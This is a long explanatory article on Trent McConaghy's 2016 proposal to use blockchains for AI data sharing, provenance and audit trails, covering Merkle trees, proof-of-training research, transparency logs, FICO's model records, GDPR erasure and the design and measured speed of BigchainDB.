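# Trent McConaghy on blockchains for AI: data sharing, provenance and audit trails

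## What McConaghy proposed in 2016

Trent McConaghy is an engineer who spent the first part of his career designing AI software and the next part founding blockchain companies. In late 2016 he joined the two subjects in a talk and then an essay, "Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence". A blockchain is a record that several parties keep together, so that no one of them can rewrite it unnoticed. McConaghy thought that records of this kind could persuade organisations to pool data they kept to themselves, could show where a dataset or a trained model came from, and could let people own and trade both. (A model, here, is the program that results when a learning algorithm has worked through a body of data.)

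### Blockchains, hashes and tokens

The company that runs an ordinary database decides who can read it and who can write to it, and its administrators can change or delete any entry, however old. Customers and business partners have to trust that the company hasn't altered past records, which is usually good enough.

A blockchain is a record that many computers with different owners each hold a copy of. Their software follows a shared procedure, called a consensus protocol, to agree on new entries. The computers add entries in batches, called blocks, and only at the end of the record. Earlier blocks are hard to alter because of hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. One common method, SHA-256, turns any file, whether a sentence or a terabyte of photographs, into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string,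 and finding a second file with the same hash is meant to be infeasible.

Each block contains the hash of the block before it. If a forger alters an entry in block 50, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 51. The forger can correct block 51, but that changes its hash too, so block 52 needs correcting, and so on up to the newest block. On a small private record this might take a few seconds, but the forger would still have to get the other keepers to accept the altered version in place of their own copies. Chained hashes on a single company's server therefore give outsiders little protection against that company, unless somebody else has kept a copy of the hashes.

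Anyone may run one of the record-keeping computers on a public network. Bitcoin, the digital currency from which the technology mostly emerged, is public. IEEE Blockchain's *Towards Advanced Artificial Intelligence using Blockchain Technologies* dates it to 2009. A permissioned network allows only approved members to run the computers, which suits users such as a group of banks.

A token is a unit on a blockchain, such as a bitcoin, that its holder can pass to someone else as payment, a reward or an access pass. The holder is whoever controls a particular private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. A token can also represent something outside the blockchain, such as a right to use a dataset, but then someone outside the blockchain has to honour it.

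### The author and the essay

McConaghy worked in AI before he turned to blockchains. He grew up on a pig farm in Canada and, at about ten, found a used book on AI at a garage sale, as Wilser recounts in *Is Crypto-AI Really a Match Made in Heaven?*. His contributor's page, The Blockchain's *Trent McConaghy*, lists AI research for Canada's defence department as an undergraduate, a first start-up in "creative AI", a doctorate in electrical engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium, and a second start-up, Solido, which used AI to help chip designers handle manufacturing variations. He began programming with Bitcoin in 2013 and co-founded ascribe, a blockchain registry meant to help digital artists get paid. That work grew into BigchainDB, a database with blockchain features. In mid-2016, over drinks, he and two friends, Simon de la Rouviere and Greg McMullen, wondered what an AI program might do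 if someone released it on Ethereum, a public blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. In Brave New Coin's *From AI to Blockchain to Data*, McConaghy recalls that he then asked how else blockchains might help AI, and that the number of answers surprised him.

He presented those answers in a talk on 7 November 2016. Dataconomy published the essay on 21 December, and BigchainDB posted it on its blog in 2017, while McConaghy was giving updated versions of the talk. In the abstract for the PyData Berlin version, listed on PyVideo as *Blockchains for Artificial Intelligence*, he calls some applications mundane yet useful, such as audit trails on AI models. He says others "appear almost unreasonable", such as AI that owns itself.

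### Three properties

The essay depends on an earlier question about what a blockchain can do that a normal database can't. McConaghy was stricter about this than many in his field. People often brought BigchainDB their "next great blockchain idea", and he estimates in a summary on his Brave New Coin author page, *Trent McConaghy*, that a traditional database would have been the best choice at least eight times in ten. For the other cases, he names three benefits of blockchains, which he explains most fully in Brave New Coin's *Three blockchain benefits, above and beyond traditional databases*.

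He calls the first of them decentralised or shared control. Companies that distrust one another can share a database that none of them controls alone. In his words, blockchains "allow enemies to work together for a common benefit". His examples are R3, a consortium of banks, and the Open Music Initiative for record labels. If the network is open to everyone, the database becomes more like a public utility.

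The next benefit is immutability, which means that nobody can change what is already written. McConaghy admits that the word is too strong and prefers "tamper resistance". Entries added over time form an audit trail, a time-ordered record that someone else can check later. His examples include land registries, educational credentials, and the histories of artworks and food.

Native assets follow from the other two. If no single party controls the record and nobody can alter past entries, an entry such as "this key holds this asset" can serve as the asset's title, and people can build exchanges on top of the record.

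At the end of the same essay, he concedes that none of this is really new. Computer scientists had worked since the early 1980s on Byzantine fault tolerance, a network's ability to agree on a correct record even when some of its members fail or send false information, and Castro and Liskov published a practical method in 1999. Work on immutable storage also went back decades, and banks had long recorded assets in databases. He says Bitcoin's main effect was to make people appreciate these existing technologies.

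If the techniques were available all along, their absence can't be the whole reason firms had not pooled their data. The case for blockchains in AI therefore has to be that firms held back because they could not agree on who would run the shared database. A blockchain would not remove other reasons for holding back.

### The six opportunities

From the three properties McConaghy derives six uses in AI. In the order of the essay's headings, which Murrell (2018) lists in *Applying Blockchain Technology to AI Systems*, they are:

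1. Organisations share data and get better models.
2. Organisations share data and get models of a new kind.
3. Developers keep audit trails on data and models, which makes predictions more trustworthy.
4. Everyone uses one global registry of training data and models.
5. Data and models become intellectual property that people can exchange.
6. An AI program runs on a blockchain network as a "decentralised autonomous organisation", or AI DAO, which holds its own money and which nobody can turn off.

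The two proposals about data sharing rely on shared control, the audit trails rely on tamper resistance, and the exchange of data and models relies on native assets. The registry needs both shared control and tamper resistance.

### Why share data?

McConaghy begins by noting that AI researchers had recently succeeded at problems that had occupied them for decades, from the board game Go to human-level speech recognition. He gives much of the credit to learning from huge amounts of data, which had "pulled error rates past the success line".

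The general reason is statistical. A model trained on few examples picks up accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. With more examples the accidents tend to cancel, and rare cases turn up often enough for the model to learn them. For something as simple as estimating an average from random samples, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. Large models follow messier curves in the same direction, provided that the new examples concern the same problem and are about as accurate as the old ones. (That proviso will matter for anyone who pools data from strangers.)

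McConaghy concludes that if good algorithms are widely available and large datasets are not, then data, rather than algorithms, keeps competitors out. In his 2017 Brave New Coin essay, he says that only a handful of companies, including Google and Facebook, have both massive datasets and the skill to use them, and that calling themselves AI companies is "merely a head fake". Many ordinary enterprises have plenty of data but don't know how to make it available, while many start-ups have the skill but badly need data. A further concern, raised in the notes to Epicenter's *IPDB*, a podcast he recorded with Coinbase co-founder Fred Ehrsam, is that the large firms' user data makes them far more likely than smaller actors to build strong AI.

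The premise about moats was common among investors for some years, but it now looks too general. *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues more carefully that a data moat can protect a business, though how well it does so depends on the business. A carmaker with far more driving data than its rivals has an advantage only if the extra data makes its cars perform materially better. The same test applies to pooled data. In some fields, a consortium's combined records will be more useful than any single member's, but in others a tenth dataset will add almost nothing to the other nine.

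McConaghy argues that when organisations merge their data silos, the data each had kept from the others, they get a "qualitatively new" dataset rather than just a bigger one. From it they can build a qualitatively new model, which can do something nobody could do before. In a hypothetical case, a carmaker has sensor logs from its cars, and an insurer has repair bills for the same cars. Doubling the logs would improve a model the carmaker could already build, but matching logs to bills, car by car, would let the two firms train a model to predict repairs from sensor readings, which neither could do alone. The claim holds only when the two datasets describe the same things and share an identifier for matching them, and a blockchain provides neither.

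McConaghy sees sharing at three scales, and he works through them in Brave New Coin's *Blockchains for Big Data*:

- Within one enterprise. A multinational may hold several copies of the same data and not know which is current, and each regional office has its own administrator. On his plan each office runs one node, meaning one of the computers that keep the database, and the offices control the whole collectively. If one or two administrators go rogue, or someone hacks an office, the data is still protected, assuming that the company also encrypts it.
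- Within a consortium. Each company runs one node, even if the companies are competitors.
- Across the planet. Data would be "just out there", a utility like electricity, on a public network that no one owns. For this he had in mind IPDB, the Interplanetary Database, which was to run on BigchainDB.

The argument gets weaker as the scale grows. A company that can't reconcile its own regional copies has a definite problem, and shared control might solve it, though the company could also just have one office run the database. At the scale of the planet, McConaghy had only a hunch. He expected new datasets, new models and new insights, but wrote, in a passage that Murrell quotes, "at this point it's so new that I can't think of any examples". He was sure that examples would emerge.

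The middle case, the consortium of competitors, also has a gap. Shared control settles who can change the record, but a firm that refuses to give its sales data to a rival is usually worried that the rival will read it. Encryption, which McConaghy does mention, protects the data from anyone without the key, but a rival that wants to train a model on it in the ordinary way needs the key and can then read the data. McConaghy seems to have known that control was not everything. He claims in the essay that blockchains encourage sharing among silos *if there is enough up-front benefit*, which somebody has to supply.

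### Data and models as property

Paying people is one way to supply it. McConaghy acknowledged that people could already claim copyright in a dataset or a model and license it to others. He thought a blockchain would improve on this by giving everyone a single, global public registry that was hard to tamper with, where they could look up who claimed what and when.

In his Brave New Coin essay on big data, McConaghy describes the asset on the blockchain as the bundle of rights in the data, backed by copyright law. Whoever controls the private key owns the asset. To license or sell it, the owner writes a transaction in a standard vocabulary for intellectual property (he recommends Coala IP), signs it and adds it to the record. The owner can also grant only some of the rights. A hospital, for instance, might let a university train models on its scans but keep the right to resell the scans. Trained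 models can be handled the same way. McConaghy hoped that this would give owners more say over how others later use their data, and that entrepreneurs would build many exchanges on a single registry. He later pursued the idea with Ocean Protocol, a network for buying and selling access to data.

A registry like this would let a buyer find the claimed owner quickly and see a dated, signed statement of the terms. But the asset is only as good as the legal right behind it, and for data that right is often weak. In the United States, copyright covers an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves, as the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory. A table of sensor readings may therefore have no copyright to register. Registration also doesn't prove that the person registering a dataset had any right to it, or prevent a buyer from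 copying the file after downloading it. Enforcement would still depend mostly on contracts and courts.

McConaghy's two hopes for data also conflict somewhat. Treating data as a utility "like air" makes it a data commons, which people may use under shared rules and usually for free, while treating it as property puts it in a data market, where owners set prices. He wanted both, and by 2017 he was describing a network of marketplaces as the way to a "world-scale data commons". In the 2016 essay, he doesn't discuss whether prices would open the silos or just add a fee for access.

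### Trustworthy or accountable?

Later writers on AI governance have found the audit trails the most attractive part of the proposal, and they tend to remember them as bolder than they were. McConaghy was concerned about "garbage in, garbage out". Sensors fail, files get corrupted and people enter bad data, and a model trained on the result is bad too. If a developer records the provenance of both the data and the model (where each came from, who changed it and how), errors become easier to find and users have better grounds for relying on the predictions. He describes a blockchain entry specifically as evidence that someone had access to the data at that point in time.

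Others went further. In February 2019 Jessica Groopman published an article on the site Experfy with a section headed "Blockchain Will Make Artificial Intelligence Accountable". *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Niforos, 2019), a note for the International Finance Corporation, refers in its subtitle to blockchain's potential to "restore trust" in AI.

Accountability is much harder to achieve than trustworthy data. It requires that a developer record everything relevant, including what the developer would prefer to leave out, that someone independent examine the record, and that any misconduct it shows have consequences. McConaghy's typical user is an engineer checking their own data pipeline, or a buyer checking a supplier's. The engineer, at least, has every reason to make honest entries, but a company that has trained a model on data it had no right to use benefits from recording as little as possible.

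## What a tamper-resistant record can prove about training

McConaghy wanted an audit trail that runs from the source of the data to the finished model. Kilroy (2023), in *AI's Opaque Box Is Actually a Supply Chain*, says that a model has a supply chain, just as ordinary goods like toothpaste do.

McConaghy also expected data to gain a reputation. If the record shows that a weather station's readings have gone into many models and nobody has found them wrong, the next user has some reason to trust that station. Jerry Cuomo of IBM describes a version of this for physical devices in RTInsights' *In Data We Trust…After You Add a Little Blockchain*. Each device gets a cryptographic identity when it is made, and a blockchain then tracks its history.

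How much a buyer can learn from such a history depends on what a single entry establishes.

### One million records, twenty hashes

Suppose a carmaker trains a model on one million sensor readings to predict repairs. It could hash the whole file of readings and log the hash, but anyone checking a single reading would then need the whole file. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, removes that need.

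The carmaker's software first hashes each reading, which gives one million hashes. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000. Another round leaves 250,000, and so on. (If a round has an odd number of hashes, the leftover one moves up unpaired.) After 20 rounds a single hash remains, called the root. The number of rounds is 20 because 2^20 is 1,048,576, the first power of two above a million, and for a billion readings it would be 30.

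The carmaker now writes a log entry containing the root of the data and the hashes of the training code, the settings and the finished model. It signs the entry with its private key and adds it to a blockchain, which shows the latest date the entry could have been written. The system in O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Planning Your BTA* links a similar set of items to each version of a model, and collects the web addresses of the training data, test data, log files and code. The log needs the hashes too, because somebody can replace the file at an address.

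A driver wants to check that a reading from her car is in the dataset. The carmaker sends her the reading and 20 partner hashes, one from each level of the tree below the root. She hashes the reading, joins the result to the partner from the lowest level, and hashes again. She repeats this up the tree and compares the final hash with the logged root. If they match, her reading was in the dataset. With SHA-256, the 20 hashes take 640 bytes.

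If someone at the carmaker later changes her brake temperature from 341 degrees to 241, the altered reading will no longer match the logged root. An engineer whose model has started to go wrong can use the same check to rule out corruption or, if every processing stage has a log entry, to find the stage where the file changed. This check works, and it is the "mundane yet useful" application that McConaghy described.

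A tamper-resistant record can't prove that a reading was correct when it was entered, for example that the brakes were ever at 341 degrees. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech and chief scientist of the blockchain company Chainlink Labs, makes the point in Blockworks' *What can blockchain do for AI?* with a photo of a flying saucer over the Washington Monument. The blockchain can show that Alice registered the photo before a certain block, but we have to trust her about whether she took it or got it from Bob, who had Photoshopped it. *Garbage in garbage out*, a study of beef exports from Australia to China, warns that data on a blockchain "may simply be immutable garbage". Finding a badly calibrated sensor takes an independent measurement. Intellyx's *VW Emissions Scandal* notes that investigators caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating the same way. Reputation helps a little,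 but only if somebody takes the measurement and reports the result.

The carmaker may also have used data that it never logged. With a sorted Merkle tree, it can prove that a record is absent from the logged dataset by showing the two neighbouring records it would fall between, but the training run may have drawn on other datasets. In Schneier on Security's *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer count completeness and accuracy at the moment of collection as parts of integrity, but hashing secures neither. Mrinal Manohar, who runs the blockchain firm Casper Labs, told Wilser that blockchain could eliminate the problem of models built from copyrighted work, but it could do so only if developers logged the copyrighted works.

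The most serious gap is the lack of any mathematical link between the hash of the model and the root of the data. The four items are in the same entry only because the carmaker put them there. It could log a properly licensed dataset next to a model it had trained on entirely different data, and every check so far would succeed.

### Tying the log to the training

The most direct test is to train the model again from the logged data, code and settings and compare hashes. This takes as much computation as the original training, and even an honest developer may fail the test, because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run and the differences build up until the hashes no longer match. Harry Grieve is a co-founder of Gensyn, which wants to train models on other people's idle computers. He told Wilser that bitcoin is hard to compute and easy to verify, whereas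 machine learning is "hard to compute, also hard to verify".

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a test that needs less computation and tolerates rounding. A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its error. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the records in each batch and hashes of those records. The trainer encrypts and signs this history and can put a timestamp for it on a public ledger. A verifier later loads one set of saved weights, repeats the steps that followed, and checks that the result is close enough to the next saved set. The verifier picks the stretches of training where the weights changed most, because a forger's shortcuts tend to show up there. If the trainer started from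 someone else's model, that model needs its own proof.

The saved weights take up space. A run of 100,000 steps with a save every 1,000 produces 100 copies of the model, or about 400 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights of four bytes each. The verifier also sees more of the data than one might expect. If a pass through the data takes S steps, the trainer saves every k steps, and the verifier checks Q stretches in each of E passes, then the verifier sees on average this share of the dataset:

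1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

If a training run makes ten passes over the data, with 1,000 steps per pass and a save every 100 steps, a verifier who checks one interval between saves per pass repeats only a tenth of the training but sees about 65 per cent of the data. A hospital or a bank may find it unacceptable to reveal that much.

Jia and colleagues considered a thief who copies a model and claims to have trained it. By their analysis, working backwards from the finished weights to a plausible training history takes at least as much computing as training does, so the thief gains nothing. That may not deter a developer that trained the model itself and wants to hide a data source, because it has the money and may be willing to pay for the computing twice. The guarantee was also short-lived, because in 2022 Zhang, Liu and colleagues published a way to forge such histories with much less computing than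 training takes.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies proof-of-learning to the key provenance question of how to show that a developer used no dataset besides the licensed one. A developer could first train on privately scraped text and then on the licensed data. To rule this out, a verifier must trace the training history back to its random starting weights, and checking all of it amounts to repeating the training. Developers may also refuse to share their training history for commercial reasons.

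Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied "proof-of-training-data", meaning any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a model. They added two techniques. First, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, and so can't search afterwards for a seed that makes a false history fit. Second, the verifier checks for the temporary overfitting that a model shows on examples it has just been trained on. If the trainer claims to have used a batch at step 5,000 but the model doesn't overfit to it around then, the claim is probably false. In their experiments these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. But the overfitting test works best on data the trainer has listed, because a verifier who suspects an omission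 must first guess what was left out.

A zero-knowledge proof would directly supply the missing link between the dataset and the model. This cryptographic method convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be that running a certain program on the dataset with this root produced the model with that hash. If the proof covers the whole run from random weights onwards, it also rules out the use of unlogged data during training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that works this way. The developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that the model was trained on the dataset, and auditors can ask further questions later without seeing either.

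McConaghy had tried zero-knowledge proofs himself, in a 2017 prototype with the Toyota Research Institute for trading self-driving car data. He reported in Brave New Coin that they were fun but too slow for industry, "Yet." For proofs of training this is still true nine years later. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of earlier systems, including Kaizen, which proves each training step of an image-recognition network, and set their own method beside them:

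| System | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' system (2023) | 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | 41,000 weights | 100 hours |
| ZkAudit (2024) | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Kaizen (2024) | 10.1 million weights | 14.7 minutes per training step |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds, with no training steps proved |

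At Kaizen's rate, proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years for a network far smaller than any current language model. Research on simpler models continues, and *ZKBoost* (2026) addresses the decision-tree method XGBoost, but Liang and colleagues call proof of full training "prohibitively expensive" for large language models.

Their own method is fast because it doesn't cover training. The developer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses some test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, not timings of one complete proof. An auditor could use the method to look for unlogged training data, since a model that predicts a particular book unusually well was probably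 trained on it. But each such test gives evidence about only one book, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

Special hardware is a less demanding way to link a model to its data. Some processors can sign a statement of which program they ran, on which inputs and with which result, so the evidence comes from the machine that did the training. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) build on this in *Atlas*, a framework for tracking models from training to deployment. The buyer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which many will find easier than trusting the developer.

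Even with a perfect proof of training, a developer could hide the use of pirated books. The developer could train one model on the books, have it write a few million pages, and log those pages as the training data of a second model. The record of the second model's training would be accurate at every step.

### Does the log need a blockchain?

A signer can put any date on a document, so a signature alone doesn't prove when someone wrote an entry. A carmaker that keeps the log on its own server can also show one version to an insurer and another to a regulator. McConaghy proposes that all three share control of the log by each running a node. The case for this is strongest where the parties can't agree on anyone to keep the record for them.

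The main alternative to a blockchain is a transparency log, which browser makers already use to monitor the certificates that identify websites. A single operator runs the log as a growing Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. Outsiders save these roots and, whenever the log has grown, can demand a short proof that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. The operator can still cheat, but if two observers compare their roots and find them inconsistent, they have signed evidence of the cheating.

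A blockchain is meant to prevent records from being rewritten, while a transparency log exposes rewriting afterwards. The difference matters for digital money, because a payee who discovers a week later that a coin was spent twice has already handed over the goods. For an audit of training data, exposure is usually enough, because the carmaker is an identifiable, regulated company and an altered log would count heavily against it in court.

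In 2017, DeepMind Health, then a division of Google's AI laboratory, announced its Verifiable Data Audit, a plan to log every use of hospital patients' data, and the reason for it, in a Merkle tree that others could check. DeepMind argued that a blockchain's resource-intensive consensus was unnecessary because hospitals and national health bodies could be relied on to check the log. *Disrupting Tech Monopolies & AI Tycoons* (Lundy, 2017), written for a firm that invests in blockchain companies, cites the project and concedes that a simple ledger with a Merkle tree is enough in most cases.

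Later standards have mostly taken the same approach. The industry coalition C2PA develops signed credentials for photographs and video, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets, software and models so that recipients can detect tampering. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes all of a model's files and signs the list of hashes. It can also record the signature in a public transparency log. Atlas also combines its hardware statements with a transparency log, and none of the three needs a blockchain.

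Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, told Wilser that much cryptographic work in AI has nothing to do with blockchains. Responding to the same doubt, Ali Yahya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that cryptography alone can't create a decentralised market or the incentives that go with it. He may be right, but his argument is about paying people for data, and a log of what a developer did doesn't require a market.

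### FICO's record of model development

The American credit-scoring company FICO uses a private blockchain to control how its staff build models. Its chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi, explains why in *Going Beyond Bitcoin* (Zoldi, 2019). In much of the banking industry, he writes, a single data scientist used to choose a model's variables and build it. When that person left, the company typically deleted their directories, and nobody could say how the model worked or what data had gone into it.

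In 2010 Zoldi introduced a document that the whole team signs before work starts. It lists the model's objectives, the required data and tests, and who will build and check each part. According to FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI*, it also specifies which algorithms the team may use. In 2018 Zoldi filed for a patent on moving the process to a blockchain. Staff now record each use of a variable, any change to its code, who made the change, which tests they ran and which manager approved it. If a rule changes, FICO can look up every production model that contains a particular variable, such as #51817.

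FICO's record shows McConaghy's audit trail working among people who want the entries to be right. It's weaker evidence for using a blockchain. FICO employs everyone who writes to the record, so it doesn't have to reconcile parties who distrust each other, and an ordinary database with signatures and an outside copy of the hashes would seem to work as well. Much of the discipline already came with the 2010 document, and Zoldi reports no comparison between that version and the blockchain one.

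He told The Wall Street Journal that companies already try to trace their training data, and that a blockchain makes it easier to get a shared, consistent record. Other firms had reason to be wary. In that article, *AI Has a Trust Problem. Can Blockchain Help?* (2024), Bousquette noted that earlier business uses of blockchain, such as supply-chain tracking, had floundered.

### Erasure and disclosure

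The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people in many cases require a company to delete their personal data. BigDATAwire (2018) warned that AI developers risk breaking this law every time they put training data or audit logs on a blockchain, where deletion is nearly impossible.

The usual reply is to keep the data in an ordinary database and put only hashes on the blockchain, so that the company can still delete a record. To make the leftover hash meaningless, the company has to join a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing, and delete the salt along with the record. Without a salt, anyone who finds the hash of a ten-digit phone number can recover the number, because there are only ten billion possibilities and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds. Even with salts, European regulators remain cautious. In draft guidelines of April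 2025, the European Data Protection Board said that companies can't excuse a failure to comply by claiming that the technology makes compliance impossible.

Erasure also weakens the audit, whatever kind of log the company keeps. Once a record is gone, nobody can repeat the training steps that used it, so a proof-of-learning check can no longer verify those steps. The trained model may still reflect the deleted record.

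Public disclosure of training data has so far relied on description rather than proof. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers could in theory make verifiable statements about their data but tend to publish general claims that nobody can check. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* argues that provenance should be a basic requirement of AI governance. The EU's AI Act has partly made it one since August 2025, by requiring developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, among other things, but doesn't require a list of every work or any hashes. An author can read such a summary but can't verify it. Data can easily be checked against a Merkle root, but the root doesn't reveal what the data contain. A regulator that wanted both a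 readable description and a way to check it could ask developers to log the root of the dataset they describe, though it would still need some way to tie that dataset to the training.

Asked in 2023 whether blockchain could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, McConaghy told Wilser, "In the near-term, it can help." But he thought that little or nothing could restrain AI far more capable than humans over the long term. He compared people who ask such systems to hold back with ants asking humans to be only as clever as ants. He put more hope in people using AI to extend their own minds.

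## BigchainDB and the attempt to build a large shared database

When McConaghy told AI developers in late 2016 that they could use a large shared blockchain, his company already had one to offer. It had released the first version of BigchainDB that February, nine months before his talk. His essay proposed a new use for an existing product and contributed to his later work on Ocean Protocol. BigchainDB came out of a problem with selling digital art.

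### Why Bitcoin was too small

McConaghy's art registry, ascribe, was meant to let people own a digital picture the way they own a bitcoin, and it used Bitcoin's blockchain to record who owned what. In its 2018 closing statement, ascribe said that one marketplace considering the service was processing 100,000 photos a day. The whole Bitcoin network was then handling about as many transactions a day, and people already thought it was clogged.

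One hundred thousand transactions a day is little more than one a second. But Bitcoin added a block of at most one megabyte about every ten minutes, which left room for perhaps seven small transactions a second, and each carried a fee. At five cents per transaction, the marketplace would have paid $5,000 a day.

With a Merkle tree, ascribe could have cut the bill by putting a day's photos under one root and recording only the root. That would have dated every photo, but it wouldn't have stopped an artist from selling the same numbered print twice, because the network has to compare each sale with earlier ones to prevent that. A property registry therefore needs a fast shared record, which a log of training data mostly doesn't need.

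McConaghy wanted a record for the whole planet. CryptoQuantalys, in *Blockchain*, quotes his 2016 standard of at least 100,000 transactions a second, room for hundreds of terabytes, and a delay of under a second. He pointed out that stock exchanges and advertising networks typically handle 100,000 to 500,000 transactions a second.

### The first design

McConaghy and his colleagues built BigchainDB by starting with a fast database and adding the features of a blockchain, while most people who wanted a bigger blockchain tried to speed up an existing one.

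A distributed database spreads its records over many servers and keeps each record on only a few of them, so every extra server adds both speed and storage space. The BigchainDB white paper reproduces Netflix's 2011 measurements of a database called Cassandra. Increasing the number of servers sixfold, from 48 to 288, raised its speed slightly more than sixfold, from about 174,000 writes a second to about 1.1 million.

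BigchainDB first used a different database, RethinkDB. A group of approved members, which the white paper calls a federation, each ran a node, and a transaction went through these steps:

1. A user signs a transaction that creates an asset or transfers one to somebody else's public key, and sends it to a node.
2. The node puts the transaction in a shared queue and assigns it to a randomly chosen member.
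3. That member checks the signature, checks that the owner hasn't already transferred the asset, and writes a block of valid transactions to the database.
4. The other members check the block and add signed votes for or against it. Each vote contains the hash of the previous block, so the votes link the blocks into a chain.
5. Once a majority has voted for the block, its transactions count. If the majority rejects it, the block stays in the database, marked as invalid.

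Members could vote on a new block before they had finished voting on the previous one, a method called blockchain pipelining. *Hybrid Blockchain Database Systems* (Ge, Loghin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the earlier block is still undecided, a voter has to make sure that nothing in the new block depends on it.

### One million writes a second

The white paper gave BigchainDB's speed as one million writes a second, and news outlets repeated the figure. IBTimes UK's *Meet BigchainDB* put it in the headline. insideBIGDATA's *BigchainDB and RethinkDB Partner to Enhance and Expand Blockchain Capabilities* (2016) says BigchainDB "can process one million writes per second". Both articles present the figure as the speed of the complete system.

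The figure makes sense only for the underlying database. A database write stores one row, whereas a BigchainDB transaction also needed a signature check, a search for earlier transfers of the asset, and a round of votes. Adding servers did not speed up the voting, because each member had to check every transaction. At a million transactions a second, each would have had to verify at least a million signatures a second. A four-core server processor of the period could verify about 70,000 a second with well-written code, so each member would have needed about fourteen such processors for the signatures alone.

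The BigchainDB white paper argued that a blockchain built on a database would inherit the database's speed. That was reasonable for storing and searching records, but the members still had to agree on the records, which was what made the system a blockchain.

### A record that one administrator could delete

In the first version, anyone who gained administrative control could delete the entire database, which was a worse problem than speed. Although each member ran a node, the software treated all the nodes as one logical database with a single set of administrative commands, so it would carry out the deletion on every member's server.

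Altering an old entry was harder, because the members had signed their votes on it and a forger would have needed their private keys to produce new votes. But deletion required no signatures. Suppose the carmaker, the insurer and the regulator keep a log of training data on such a network, and the log shows that the carmaker used data it had no right to. The carmaker's administrator can't alter the entry but can delete the whole log. Unless one of the others has saved a copy elsewhere, the evidence is gone, much as if the carmaker had kept the log on its own server and deleted it there.

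The first version also lacked Byzantine fault tolerance. It could cope with a crashed node, but the underlying database relied on working nodes being honest. BigchainDB's early documentation lists protection against dishonest nodes as a planned option and warns that it would cause a "severe dropoff in performance". It justifies the omission on the grounds that none of the large databases then used in industry had this protection, and that firewalls and careful handling of keys did more for security in practice.

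This is a good defence of an ordinary database, because companies that run Cassandra or MongoDB own all of their servers and don't expect any of them to send false data. But BigchainDB was for organisations that distrusted each other, and McConaghy's case for using a blockchain began with shared control. In the 2016 version, that shared control depended on no member abusing it.

### Version 2.0

The company released a redesign in 2018. Each node now has its own MongoDB database, and only that node's BigchainDB server can write to it. The nodes agree on new blocks through Tendermint, a consensus program that tolerates dishonest members. When a user submits a transaction, the local server checks it and passes it to Tendermint, which circulates it to the other nodes. Once the nodes agree on a block, each server updates its own database.

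Tendermint works as long as fewer than a third of the nodes fail or act dishonestly. In a network of four, a block needs three votes. If only one node is dishonest, two conflicting blocks can't both be accepted, because at least two nodes would have to vote for both and an honest node never does. In general, a network needs 3*f* + 1 nodes to tolerate *f* bad ones.

The carmaker, the insurer and the regulator would therefore need a fourth member. With three nodes, every block needs all three votes, so any of them could halt the log by switching off its machine, though none could rewrite it alone.

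An administrator who goes rogue can now damage only one copy. According to BigchainDB's documentation for the new version, the administrator can't transfer other people's assets, because that requires the owners' private keys. This addresses the flaws of 2016 provided that the members are independent, but if one company hosts all four nodes, its administrator can still delete everything.

But the redesign gave up some of the original idea. In the first version, each record sat on only a few servers, so the network's capacity grew as servers joined. Thirty servers with ten terabytes each, keeping three copies of every record, can hold 100 terabytes of data. In version 2.0, every node stores everything, so the same thirty servers can hold only ten. According to BigchainDB's documentation, every node can also read all the stored data. That is a further drawback for competitors who want to pool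 sales figures, unless they encrypt the figures or record only hashes.

### How fast was it?

Ge and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, tested BigchainDB 2.2.2 against other systems that combine a database with a blockchain. They sent 100,000 transactions, half reads and half updates, to networks of four nodes. Two of the networks ran Veritas, which they implemented from other researchers' design. One used Kafka, a messaging system that tolerates nodes that crash but not nodes that send false information, and the other used Tendermint. The table gives the best result for each system.

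| System | Protection against dishonest nodes | Transactions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Veritas with Kafka | No | 27,335 |
| Veritas with Tendermint | Yes | 1,742 |
| BigchainDB 2.2.2 | Yes | 175 |
| BlockchainDB, on a private Ethereum network | Yes | 30 |

Comparing the two versions of Veritas suggests that protection against dishonest members makes the system about sixteen times slower. BigchainDB's early documentation correctly predicted a severe drop. But BigchainDB was another ten times slower than the version of Veritas that also used Tendermint for consensus, so Tendermint can't be the reason for that further gap.

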